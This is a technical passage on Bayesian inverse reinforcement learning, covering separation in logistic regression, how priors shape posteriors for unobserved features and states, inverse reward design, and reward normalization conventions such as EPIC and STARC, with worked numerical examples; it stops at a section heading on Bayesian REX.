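For n = 10 and β = 1, the likelihood is about 0.001 at d = 0, 0.04 at d = 1, 0.62 at d = 3 and 0.98 at d = 6, and almost 1 beyond that. Ten correct choices are therefore strong evidence against a small difference, but they hardly distinguish a difference of 6 from one of 60 or 600. Above d = 6, the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior.

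A longer record without mistakes raises the lower limit on d but sets no upper limit. If d were below about 1.05, the probability of ten correct choices in a row would be under 5%. For 100 correct choices, the corresponding limit is 3.5, and for 1,000 it is 5.8. Each tenfold increase in the record adds about 2.3 to the lower limit.

The next table shows the posterior for d after ten correct choices with β = 1, under five priors.

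| Prior for d | Posterior median | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1.4 (two independent rewards with variance 1) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 to 4.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.1 to 9.8 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 6.1 | does not exist | 1.5 to 129 |
| Flat over all real numbers | no posterior | no posterior | no posterior |

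The lower ends of the intervals are all between 0.8 and 2.1, but the upper ends range from 4.1 to 129. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like a Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

The flat prior gives no valid posterior because the likelihood approaches 1 as d grows, so the area under the curve is infinite. Cutting the prior off at a large bound gives a valid posterior, but the bound then determines the posterior mean. The mean is 51 with a uniform prior from −100 to 100, and 501 with one from −1,000 to 1,000.

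A single mistake would solve this problem, because it multiplies the likelihood by 1/(1 + exp(βd)), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. After ten correct choices and one mistake, the flat prior gives a proper posterior with a mean of 2.8 and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.0.

In a larger problem, one mistake is rarely enough to limit the scale of the reward. If some reward makes every recorded action the only best one, multiplying that reward by a growing constant pushes the probability of the whole record towards 1. When rewards can differ freely for every state and action, even a record with many mistakes sets no limit on how bad an action could be if the demonstrator visited the state but never took that action there. With 100 states, 4 actions and 500 recorded choices, there would usually be many such actions.

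### Separation in logistic regression

Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a "yes" outcome as a weighted sum of predictors, such as age and income, with weights estimated from the data. The two-action problem is a logistic regression with d as its only weight. Separation occurs when some weighted sum of the predictors divides the "yes" outcomes perfectly from the "no" outcomes, as when every infected patient in a study is over 25 and every uninfected one is under 25. Scaling up the weights in that sum then always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best.

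Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, extend the conditions for separation to people who choose among several options to maximize utility, a setting closer to IRL. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite best fit and for a proper posterior under a wide class of improper priors. Chen and Shao (2001), in *Propriety of posterior distribution for dichotomous quantal response models*, give such conditions for a uniform prior and two possible outcomes.

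Software doesn't always make separation obvious. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) fitted a logistic regression to each of a series of surveys on US presidential elections. In the 1964 survey, no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the best-fitting weight for race was infinite. The standard program still printed a finite number, which depended only on when the algorithm stopped.

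Gelman and colleagues recommend adjusting the predictors to a common scale, then putting a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5 on each weight and one with scale 10 on the constant term. They argue that a typical change in a predictor rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 5, enough to move a probability from 0.01 to 0.5. They prefer the Cauchy to a Gaussian because it allows an occasional very large weight and predicted better in tests on many datasets. They summarize the posterior by its peak, which is finite even when the predictors perfectly separate the outcomes.

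The posterior mean can be infinite. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove that under independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a weight exists unless the sign of its predictor alone separates the outcomes. The posterior mean is also infinite in the ten-choice example. For large d, the posterior density falls like 1/d², so d times the density falls only like 1/d, and its integral is infinite. Under a Gaussian prior, or a Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom, the posterior mean always exists, because the prior has a mean and the likelihood is never more than 1. Analysts using Bayesian IRL often report the mean reward or plan with it, but the average of a finite set of samples is always finite, even when the posterior has no finite mean.

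Even when the means exist, Ghosh and colleagues find that Cauchy priors can produce implausibly large weights. They analysed a dataset of heart scans with separation, fitting the model to 80 patients and testing it on another 187. The posterior mean of one weight was 10.02 under the Cauchy prior and 2.73 under a Gaussian with the same scale. The Cauchy model misclassified about 51 of the test patients and the Gaussian model about 47. A nearly fourfold difference in the weight barely changed the predictions, much as reward gaps of 6 and 60 predict almost the same behaviour. For a full Bayesian analysis under separation, Ghosh and colleagues recommend Gaussian priors, or Student-t priors with seven degrees of freedom if robustness is a concern. If only a point estimate is needed, they consider the peak of the posterior under Gelman and colleagues' Cauchy prior a fast alternative.

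A very wide Gaussian prior would not be neutral either. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) shows that as the prior on one logistic weight widens, its predictions eventually concentrate on two extreme outcomes. In the two-action problem with β = 1, a prior standard deviation of 10 on each reward puts d beyond ±5 with probability 72%. Before seeing any choices, the analyst would expect most demonstrators to make a mistake less than once in 100 choices.

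The limit of 5 on the log-odds scale may also be too low for IRL. It concerns choice probabilities, so it applies to βd, and a βd of 5 means about one mistake in 150 choices. That may be reasonable for choosing between coffee and tea, but a driver deciding whether to steer into oncoming traffic makes far fewer mistakes. In such cases, a light-tailed prior chosen for stability would make βd look smaller than it is, and demonstrations without mistakes could not correct the error.

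## What does the posterior say about features and states absent from the demonstrations?

A feature or state can be missing from the demonstrations for different reasons. It is avoided if the demonstrator could have reached it and didn't, which is evidence about its reward. It is untested if it was the same under every choice the demonstrator had, in which case its reward keeps its conditional prior. It is unmodelled if the analyst left it out of the reward function, in which case the posterior contains no uncertainty about it.

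Suppose an analyst has a log of a hiker's routes and wants to know how the hiker feels about mud. Each step has a reward of −1, each muddy cell adds an unknown weight w to the reward, and w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The direct path crosses one muddy cell, and a dry detour takes two more steps. If β = 1, the hiker takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + exp(2 + w)). The table shows what the analyst can conclude about w after ten trips.

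| Why the log contains no information from muddy steps | Posterior mean of w | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided: the hiker took the detour all ten times | −11 | −24 to −4.2 |
| Untested: no available route had any mud | 0 | −20 to 20 |
| Unmodelled: the reward function counts only steps | none (the model treats w as 0) | none |

The ten detours in the first row limit w only from above, because a record with no mistakes limits it on only one side. The lower end of the interval comes almost entirely from the prior.

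The first two rows can come from identical logs. If a fence blocked the muddy path, the hiker had no choice, but an analyst who didn't know about the fence would conclude that the hiker dislikes mud. The absence of a feature or state is evidence about the reward only if the analyst knows which options the demonstrator had.

The case in the third row is the most dangerous because nothing in the output reveals the problem. The model assigns a muddy route the same value as a dry one of the same length, and more demonstrations on dry ground would only make its other estimates more precise.

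### A route through k cells

Suppose mud is untested, and its weight w has the prior N(0, σ²), independent of the other weights. In a new environment, a route crosses k muddy cells. Its undiscounted return is kw plus terms for the other features, so mud contributes a standard deviation of kσ. With σ = 10 and k = 5, that is 50, however many trips the analyst has watched. The other terms become more certain as demonstrations accumulate, until nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the route's return comes from mud.

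The errors add up because all five cells share one weight. If each cell had its own independent reward with the same prior, some would probably be better than expected and others worse, and the standard deviation of the total would be √5 × 10, or about 22. The choice between two routes depends on the difference in how many muddy cells they cross. The mud rewards of a route with five muddy cells and one with three differ by 2w, which has a standard deviation of 20, while routes with the same number of muddy cells have the same mud reward whatever w is.

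A feature can vary in training without the demonstrations fully identifying its weight. Suppose mud and shade always occur together on the training map. The hiker's choices then depend only on the sum of the mud and shade weights. If that sum is −6 and the weights have independent priors with standard deviation 10, unlimited demonstrations leave each weight with a posterior mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The analyst can predict the return from a muddy cell in the shade exactly, but not from a muddy cell in the sun.

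### The unvisited cell in a 3 × 3 gridworld

The 3 × 3 grid from the ValueWalk experiments of Bajgar and colleagues also contains an unsafe cell, at the top centre, with a reward of −30. It lies between the top left corner, where the demonstrator always starts, and the top right corner, the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The demonstrator avoids the unsafe cell in all 50 demonstration steps. Rewards depend only on the state, and each has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Two different samplers gave matching results, so the samples are a good guide to the exact posterior.

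Almost all of the posterior probability was on rewards that made the unsafe cell worse than the two cells below it. The analyst knows the layout, so they know the demonstrator could have reached the goal in two moves through the top centre but took a longer route. AVRIL, a faster approximate method that didn't use the layout, gave the unsafe cell about the same reward as most other cells.

The detour shows that the cell is bad, but hardly shows how bad. If moves always succeed, γ is 0.9 and the seven remaining cells have reward 0, the long route is better whenever the unsafe cell's reward is below −1.7. With β = 3, the value used in the paper, a reward of −5 would then already make the demonstrator take the shortcut only about once in 7,000 attempts. Fifty steps can't distinguish −5 from −30, so the prior determines most of the posterior's shape below −5. Under that prior, a reward of −30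 is three standard deviations from the mean.

The inference also assumes that rewards depend only on states. If each action had a separate reward, the cell could have a high reward but also a penalty for entering it, like the pantry in the earlier example.

The sign of the goal's reward was less certain under the posterior than the sign of the reward in the cell the demonstrator never entered, even though they visited the goal repeatedly. Samples of the goal's reward included both positive and mildly negative values, since the demonstrator may have been escaping bad rewards elsewhere.

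This uncertainty comes from a direction in reward space that demonstrations cannot identify. At γ = 0.9, subtracting 12 from the goal's reward and 1.2 from every other cell's lowers the value of every cell by 12, so it doesn't affect any choice. The goal's reward would then be −2 and an ordinary cell's −1.2. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the goal's reward would have a posterior mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 9.6, barely less than the prior's 10. The probability of a negative reward would be 36%, but the probability of a reward below −20 would be under 1%, because the prior makes such values rare.

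A few demonstrations can leave much of the uncertainty about rewards in place. Later work by Bajgar and colleagues on Q-based variational inference includes an example on a second 3 × 3 grid, where the goal is worth 100 and the prior standard deviation is 66. The demonstrator reaches the goal five times while avoiding an obstacle. In at least five of the nine cells, samples from the exact posterior still had a standard deviation between 40 and 64.

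Wide posteriors like these can still be well calibrated. The same paper tested 100 random 8 × 8 grids with five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the demonstrator visited at most 25 of the 64 cells. The sampler's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 89% of cells. The intervals for unvisited cells were reliable because the prior had the same mean and spread as the distribution that generated the rewards, a match that analysts of human behaviour cannot guarantee.

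### Priors that link visited and unvisited states

With independent priors, learning that one patch of grass is pleasant doesn't directly change the estimate for the next patch. Most analysts think it should, so they use priors under which similar states have similar rewards. A Gaussian process does this with a kernel, which gives the prior covariance between the rewards of any two states based on their features. A common choice is σ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the feature values and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls as d grows.

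Suppose the analyst knows that one cell has a reward of 5 and wants to predict the reward of an unvisited cell at distance 1. The prior standard deviation is 10.

| Length-scale ℓ | Prior correlation | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the precision in the last row comes from an assumption about how smooth the reward is. We can't use the demonstrations to test that assumption in places the demonstrator never went. If the unvisited cell is a cliff edge, a long length-scale produces a confident and badly wrong prediction.

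The choice of features matters as much as the length-scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) points out that predictions for new states rely on the assumption that states with nearby features have similar rewards. If the features are colours from a camera, red flowers and red-hot metal may have nearby features, and the model would then predict similar rewards for them.

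When the features are right, such a prior can generalize very well. Levine, Popović and Koltun tested one in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, using grids of coloured objects. Being near an object of one colour was good if an object of a second colour was also nearby, and bad if not. With 16 or more short demonstrations on a 32 × 32 grid, their method found rewards whose optimal policies did as well as the true reward's. These rewards also worked well on new grids, which rearranged objects of the same colours and so contained new states but no new features.

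The method was not designed to report uncertainty and is much less suited to it. It learns a relevance weight for each feature, with a penalty that favours small weights. If a feature never varies in training, its weight has almost no effect on the fit, so the penalty pulls it towards zero. When the weight is zero, two states that differ only in that feature have perfectly correlated rewards, so the kernel treats an untested feature as irrelevant. To save computation, Levine and colleagues also set the rewards at most states to their predicted means, with zero variance.

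Some analysts base the length-scale on the demonstrations. For tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the ValueWalk experiments used length-scales roughly equal to how much each feature changes in one step. This is cautious because the correlation falls to about 0.01 at three length-scales, so the posterior soon returns to the prior. The later variational method starts from similar values and adjusts them during training to fit the demonstrations. In both methods, the starting values describe how fast the demonstrator moves, which needn't match how fast the reward changes.

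Random hold-out tests are a weak check on this kind of generalization. In one experiment, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) used observed behaviour in 60 of 120 states to predict the rewards in the rest. Hidden states in such a test tend to lie among the observed ones, so passing it doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough for a state with an unfamiliar feature.

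Sharing one weight among all cells of a type is the extreme form of correlation, so a few choices about mud inform the estimate for every muddy cell on every future map. But if muddy cells differ from one another with a standard deviation of 4, the total for a new route through five of them has a standard deviation of √5 × 4, or about 9, even when the analyst knows the average exactly. A model with a single shared weight would give 0 in this case, because it leaves out the variation between muddy cells.

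### Inverse reward design

Robots often get their rewards from engineers instead of from demonstrations, and engineers sometimes leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on terrain with no lava, so she never thinks to penalize it. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

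Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. With w for the weights of the true reward, the posterior is

p(w | proxy) ∝ p(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where φ holds the average feature totals that a robot would collect in training if it followed the proxy. The normalizing term Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that Alice could have written.

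The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ is 0 for every possible proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of the exponential and Z(w), and its distribution given the other weights is the same as in the prior. The value Alice's reward implied for lava does not affect the posterior, because any other value would have produced the same behaviour in training.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two approximations, one of which replaces Z(w) with the normalizing term from maximum-entropy IRL. With this replacement, the method amounts to ordinary Bayesian IRL on imaginary demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

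"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a gridworld named Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of each test map was lava. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy reward literally.

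In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. When the proxy was a linear function of those measurements, the results were about as good as before. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the inference had to rely on those labels.

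The posterior alone did not keep the robot out of the lava, because with a prior centred on 0, the expected lava weight is also 0, and a robot that planned with the average reward would treat lava as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paired the posterior with a risk-averse planner, which guards against the worst sampled rewards. They acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one in training.

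They also warn that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward would describe Alice's wishes, so her preference would be unmodelled rather than uncertain.

### Asking for the missing evidence

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) found that the original inverse reward design method often remained too uncertain to generalize well. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include the overnight penalty because the program already picks the right flight in training. Inverse reward design infers from her final reward only that this flight is the best.

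They address this by asking her to choose between rewards that lead to worse flights. One query offers two rewards that both ignore stops. An agent optimizing the first would buy a $6 overnight flight, and an agent optimizing the second would buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2. The query tests a previously untested trade-off without changing the training flights.

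Choosing the most informative queries led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did, both in simulations with 100 flights described by 20 features and on a navigation task. The simulated designers followed the assumed choice model exactly, so the results don't show how well real people would answer.

One of these experiments shows the danger of leaving preferences out of the model. The true reward included interactions between features, but one version of the inference assumed a linear reward. Its posterior became narrow, but its decisions in new environments were still poor. The version that allowed interactions did better, even though the queries used only linear rewards.

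Mindermann and colleagues note that questions about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from it. To learn the weight of lava, someone has to put lava on the map or start the demonstrator near some. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose starting states. In one of its gridworlds, mud, water and lava each have an unknown reward that is the same for all cells of that type. One of the paper's methods starts the next demonstration in the state where it is expected to give the most information about the rewards.

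They contrast this with an earlier rule that selects states where the demonstrator's next actions are hard to predict. Their grid includes a jail, a cell that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks at random. Under the earlier rule, the learner can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever, even though the randomness doesn't mean there is more to learn from them.

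Even a well-chosen starting state may not help if the demonstrator doesn't need the behaviour in question. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider an expert who faces two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. The expert knows which door hides the gold and opens it at once. A learner who doesn't know should listen at the doors first, but the expert never listens. The demonstrations therefore put an upper bound on the reward for listening, since the expert would listen if the reward were high enough, but they put no lower bound on it.

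Vuorio and colleagues therefore take the reward for listening from a separate prior, which replaces whatever the IRL step inferred for those states. In their experiments, the learner's behaviour depended on this prior. As the prior mean approached the highest possible reward, the learner listened more and found the gold more often, but at the maximum it never opened a door. With lower means, it listened less and met the tiger more often.

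## How do normalization conventions change the reported uncertainty?

Analysts often deal with unidentified directions by reporting one reward from each equivalence class, chosen by a rule called a normalization convention. In the two-room example, an analyst could fix the reward for switching rooms at 0 in both rooms. Reward 1, which gives 1 for each step spent staying in the warm room, is the only member of its class that satisfies this rule, so the analyst would report it even if the true reward were reward 2. A second analyst could fix the reward for staying at 0 instead, and would then report reward 2, which gives 9 for entering the warm room and −10 for leaving it.

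The two analysts would also report very different uncertainties. Suppose the person is entropy-regularised with λ = 1, both analysts have seen the same 1,000 choices in each room, and the priors are too wide to matter. The first analyst's two free rewards have standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.05, while the second analyst's are about 0.5.

The table lists the common conventions. The last two, EPIC and STARC, are canonical forms, which convert every member of a class into the same reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues introduced STARC in *STARC* (2023).

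| Convention | What the analyst does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Sets one reward to 0 and measures the others from it | An additive constant (or all shaping, if one action has reward 0 in every state) |
| Centring | Subtracts the average reward | An additive constant |
| Bounded box | Excludes rewards outside a fixed range | Nothing, but it cuts each class short |
| Unit length | Divides the rewards or weights by their length | Scale |
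| EPIC | Cancels shaping, then compares rewards by their correlation | Shaping and scale |
| STARC | Cancels shaping and redistribution, then divides by a measure of size | Shaping, redistribution and scale |

### Before any demonstrations

Suppose a customer can choose coffee, tea or juice, and the three rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Even before anyone observes a choice, the standard deviations depend on the normalization convention.

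| Convention | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Coffee minus tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Juice as reference | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Centred | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.41 |

The 0 for juice comes from choosing juice as the reference, not from any knowledge about juice. With coffee as the reference, the 0 would be in the coffee column. The correlation between the rewards for coffee and tea also changes, from 0 without a convention to 0.5 with juice as the reference and −0.5 after centring. Only the last column is the same in every row, because it is a difference between two rewards and each convention changes both by the same amount.

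Unlimited choices among the three drinks would reveal all the differences in their rewards. The standard deviations would then be 0 under both conventions but 0.58 without a convention, because the common level of the rewards would still be unknown. All three rows would describe the same posterior.

### Relabelling samples or changing the prior

An analyst can apply a normalization convention after sampling or build it into the prior. In the first case, the analyst samples from the posterior without a convention and then converts each sample, for example by subtracting the juice reward from all three rewards. This leaves every difference between rewards the same. In the second case, the analyst fixes juice at 0 and gives coffee and tea independent priors with variance 1, which changes the analyst's beliefs about the differences.

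Suppose juice was never on the menu, and unlimited choices have shown that the customer prefers coffee to tea by exactly 1. The table shows the posterior for how much the customer prefers coffee to juice.

| Prior | Mean of coffee minus juice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent rewards, any reference subtracted afterwards | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Coffee fixed at 0, the others independent | 0 | 1 |
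| Tea fixed at 0, the others independent | 1 | 1 |
| Juice fixed at 0, the others independent | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The evidence is the same in every row. The last three priors each fix one drink's reward, which makes that drink less likely to be the best or the worst. With juice fixed at 0, for example, the prior probability that juice is the best drink is 25% instead of 33%. If one option really is worth 0 to the customer, as when walking away is worth nothing, the fixed value is knowledge that belongs in the prior. Otherwise, the lower probability is a side effect of which drink was chosen as the reference.

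Centring does not have this side effect here because the Gaussian priors have equal variances, which makes the sum of the rewards independent of their differences. With unequal variances, as in the earlier café example, building centring into the prior would change beliefs about the differences.

Discrete choice researchers have debated these normalization conventions for decades for the multinomial probit model. In this model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, and the utilities contain Gaussian noise that can be correlated between options. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the choice.

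*A Bayesian analysis of the multinomial probit model using marginal data augmentation* (Imai and van Dyk, 2005) compares several ways of handling the scale. McCulloch and Rossi's 1994 method puts a prior on the parameters with the scale left free, samples from that larger model and converts the samples to identified parameters. The drawback is that analysts set the prior on the identified parameters only indirectly, so they have to inspect it, for example by simulation, to find out what they have assumed.

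Suppose a traveller's weights on time and cost have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The value of time is the ratio of the two weights, so its implied prior is a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and a 95% range from −12.7 to 12.7. An analyst who chose the Gaussians for convenience probably didn't intend this prior on the value of time.

McCulloch, Polson and Rossi (2000), in *A Bayesian analysis of the multinomial probit model with fully identified parameters*, instead fixed one of the noise variances at 1 and put the prior directly on the identified parameters. This makes the assumptions easier to read, but Imai and van Dyk report that the sampler can take much longer to converge. Their own method also puts the prior on the identified parameters, but uses the free scale only inside the sampler, to speed convergence. A Bayesian IRL analyst could do the same, choosing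 a prior for the identified part of the reward and letting the sampler move through the unidentified directions.

The choice of reference option matters in probit models too. In *A Symmetric Prior for Multinomial Probit Models*, Burgette, Puelz and Hahn (2019) calculated the prior distribution of the probability that a person picks a particular option out of three, first with that option as the reference and then with another. The average probability was nearly the same both times, but the distribution was more concentrated when the option was the reference. In marketing data, switching the reference also substantially changed the posterior purchase probabilities.

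Burgette and colleagues expect the effect to fade with more data, but warn that choices provide information slowly, so the effect can persist at sample sizes typical in business and economics. To address this, they make the utilities sum to zero and use a prior that treats all options alike. They see nothing inherently wrong with a reference option, but finding a prior that compensates for the asymmetry it creates is hard.

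### Canonical forms for sequential problems

In a sequential problem, subtracting a constant removes only one of the many shaping directions. EPIC removes all of them with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The analyst draws S, A and S′ independently from chosen distributions over states and actions. If shaping raises the potential of state s, it lowers every reward for leaving s. The first term inside the brackets adjusts for the next state's potential, the second for the current state's potential, and the third for any constant. Gleave and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by shaping have the same canonical form.

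With uniform distributions, rewards 1 and 2 from the two-room example both become −0.225 for staying in the cold room, 0.225 for moving to the warm one, 0.725 for staying there and −0.725 for leaving. These numbers only show how each action compares with a random choice in the same room. A reader who didn't know about the convention might take the −0.725 to mean that the person dislikes leaving the warm room.

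STARC is a family of methods. One version subtracts the value function of a fixed policy, and if that policy chooses actions at random, it gives the same four numbers in this house. Another picks the smallest reward in the class by sum of squares. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, uses this as its standard version. The smallest reward is also the posterior mean under independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, which means that posterior mean includes a normalization convention even if the analyst never chose one.

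The next table shows the posterior standard deviations in the two rooms when the policy is known exactly and each reward has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. The analyst applies each convention to the samples after drawing them.

| Convention | Cold room, stay | Warm room, stay | Cold room, switch | Warm room, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Cold room, stay" set to 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
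| Centred | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shaping removed by EPIC or STARC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are correct, because the demonstrations have identified the equivalence class exactly. But they would be misleading as a description of what the analyst knows about the person's feelings, since rewards 1 and 2 are both still possible. The uncertainty in the first row is large because of the prior. In the second and third rows, the "stay" rewards look almost certain while the "switch" rewards do not, although the data identify neither.

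EPIC and STARC also differ in which rewards they treat as equivalent. In the earlier bus example, STARC gives the passenger's two possible rewards the same canonical form because their averages are equal. EPIC doesn't, so samples converted with EPIC could still vary in a direction that the passenger's choices can't reveal. But that variation would matter if the bus became less reliable, because the two rewards would then have different averages. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be independent of the transition probabilities so that it could compare rewards for use in new environments.

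EPIC depends on the distributions of S, A and S′. Raising the reward for a single transition also changes the canonical rewards for other transitions. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, raising one reward by 1 changes the correction for any transition by at most about 0.0025. In the two-room house, the limit is 0.36. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions, which limit the influence of any one uncertain reward.

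After cancelling shaping, both methods remove the scale. STARC can measure size by the length of the reward vector or by the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. The choice of measure affects how well a distance between rewards predicts regret, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues tested this in random environments with 32 states. One STARC version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret when it measured size and distance by sums of squares, and 0.873 when it used absolute values. For EPIC's canonical form, changing the measures lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

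In large environments, analysts have to estimate canonical forms by sampling, which can reintroduce some of the spread. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but they estimated about 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a randomly generated reward. They attribute the error to noise, which always increases the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. An analyst who canonicalized posterior samples this way could mistake estimation noise for uncertainty about the reward.

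### Mapping equivalent rewards to one point

BO-IRL, from Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, uses the behaviour that a reward predicts to decide which rewards to treat as equivalent. For each demonstrated trajectory τ, the method samples other trajectories with the same starting state and length, and computes

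ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / ( exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′)) ),

where R(τ) is the discounted total reward of the trajectory and the sum runs over the sampled alternatives τ′. With several demonstrations, each reward function becomes a list of such numbers. Shaping changes every total by nearly the same amount, so equivalent rewards end up at almost the same point.

The match is exact only in the limit of long trajectories, or when all the trajectories end in the same state. Suppose two trajectories end in different rooms whose potentials differ by 10. With γ = 0.9 and trajectories of 20 steps, shaping changes the difference between their totals by 1.2, which multiplies the ratio of their exponentials by more than 3. After 50 steps, the change is only 0.05. The comparison still depends on the reward's scale, since multiplying a reward by 2 doubles the differences between totals.

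Balakrishnan and colleagues use this mapping to search for rewards that fit the demonstrations. They fit a Gaussian process to the likelihood over the mapped points, so evaluating one reward gives information about all its equivalents. On a road network in the Swedish town of Borlänge, the search found long bands of good rewards, each with a suitable trade-off between travel time and left turns. The standard Bayesian IRL method, with a uniform prior, concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that fitted equally well. Under that prior, rewards that fit equally well have equal posterior density, so the exact posterior would have included those regions.

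The error bars from BO-IRL show how uncertain the method is about the likelihood of rewards it has not evaluated, whereas error bars from a reward posterior show uncertainty about the reward itself. BO-IRL's error bars would shrink to zero if it could evaluate every reward, even though a large set of equally good rewards would remain.

### Unit length and false certainty

Suppose a hiker's reward for a route is w1 times the number of viewpoints plus w2 times the amount of shade. The analyst requires w1² + w2² = 1 and gives every direction equal prior probability. All the routes in the log have the same shade, so the hiker's choices depend only on w1. If the choices show that w1 is at least 0.95, w2 must lie between −0.31 and 0.31 under this constraint, and the standard deviation of w2 falls from 0.71 to 0.18. With independent Gaussian priors on the two weights instead of the constraint, the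 distribution of w2 would not have changed.

The conclusion about shade can also be badly wrong. Suppose the hiker's true weights are 1 for viewpoints and 3 for shade, and β is 1. If two routes differ only by one viewpoint, the hiker picks the one with the extra viewpoint 73% of the time. An analyst who fixes β at 1 and requires unit length can only match this rate with w1 = 1, which leaves 0 for w2. With enough choices, the analyst would become almost certain that the hiker doesn't care about shade.

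The error comes from fixing both the length and β. Together they limit how reliably the hiker can choose between routes, because no weights of length 1 can produce a rate above 73% in this example. If the analyst estimates β as well, the same choices show only that β × w1 = 1. The hiker could have w1 = 1 and β = 1, or w1 = 0.32 and β = 3.2, so the large weight on shade remains possible. Fixing the length is then mostly a choice of units, although the prior on β still affects how plausible each combination is.

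With more features, the reported uncertainty about untested weights can become either too small or too large. If 64 weights have unit length and every direction is equally likely, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.125. Learning that one weight is 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of every untested weight to about 0.055. Learning instead that 32 weights are close to 0 raises it to about 0.18 for the other 32, because the convention requires them to make up the full length.

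Dividing by the length after sampling avoids these problems but hides information about scale that the demonstrator's mistakes may have provided. In the one-state problem with two actions, centring the rewards and dividing by their length turns every sample into either (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose the posterior for the difference d has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1, so the analyst knows that the two actions are almost equally good. After conversion, the first reward has a standard deviation of 0.65, which looks like great uncertainty. If d instead had mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5, almost every converted sample would be the same, and the uncertainty about the size of d would disappear.

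### The convention in Bayesian REX

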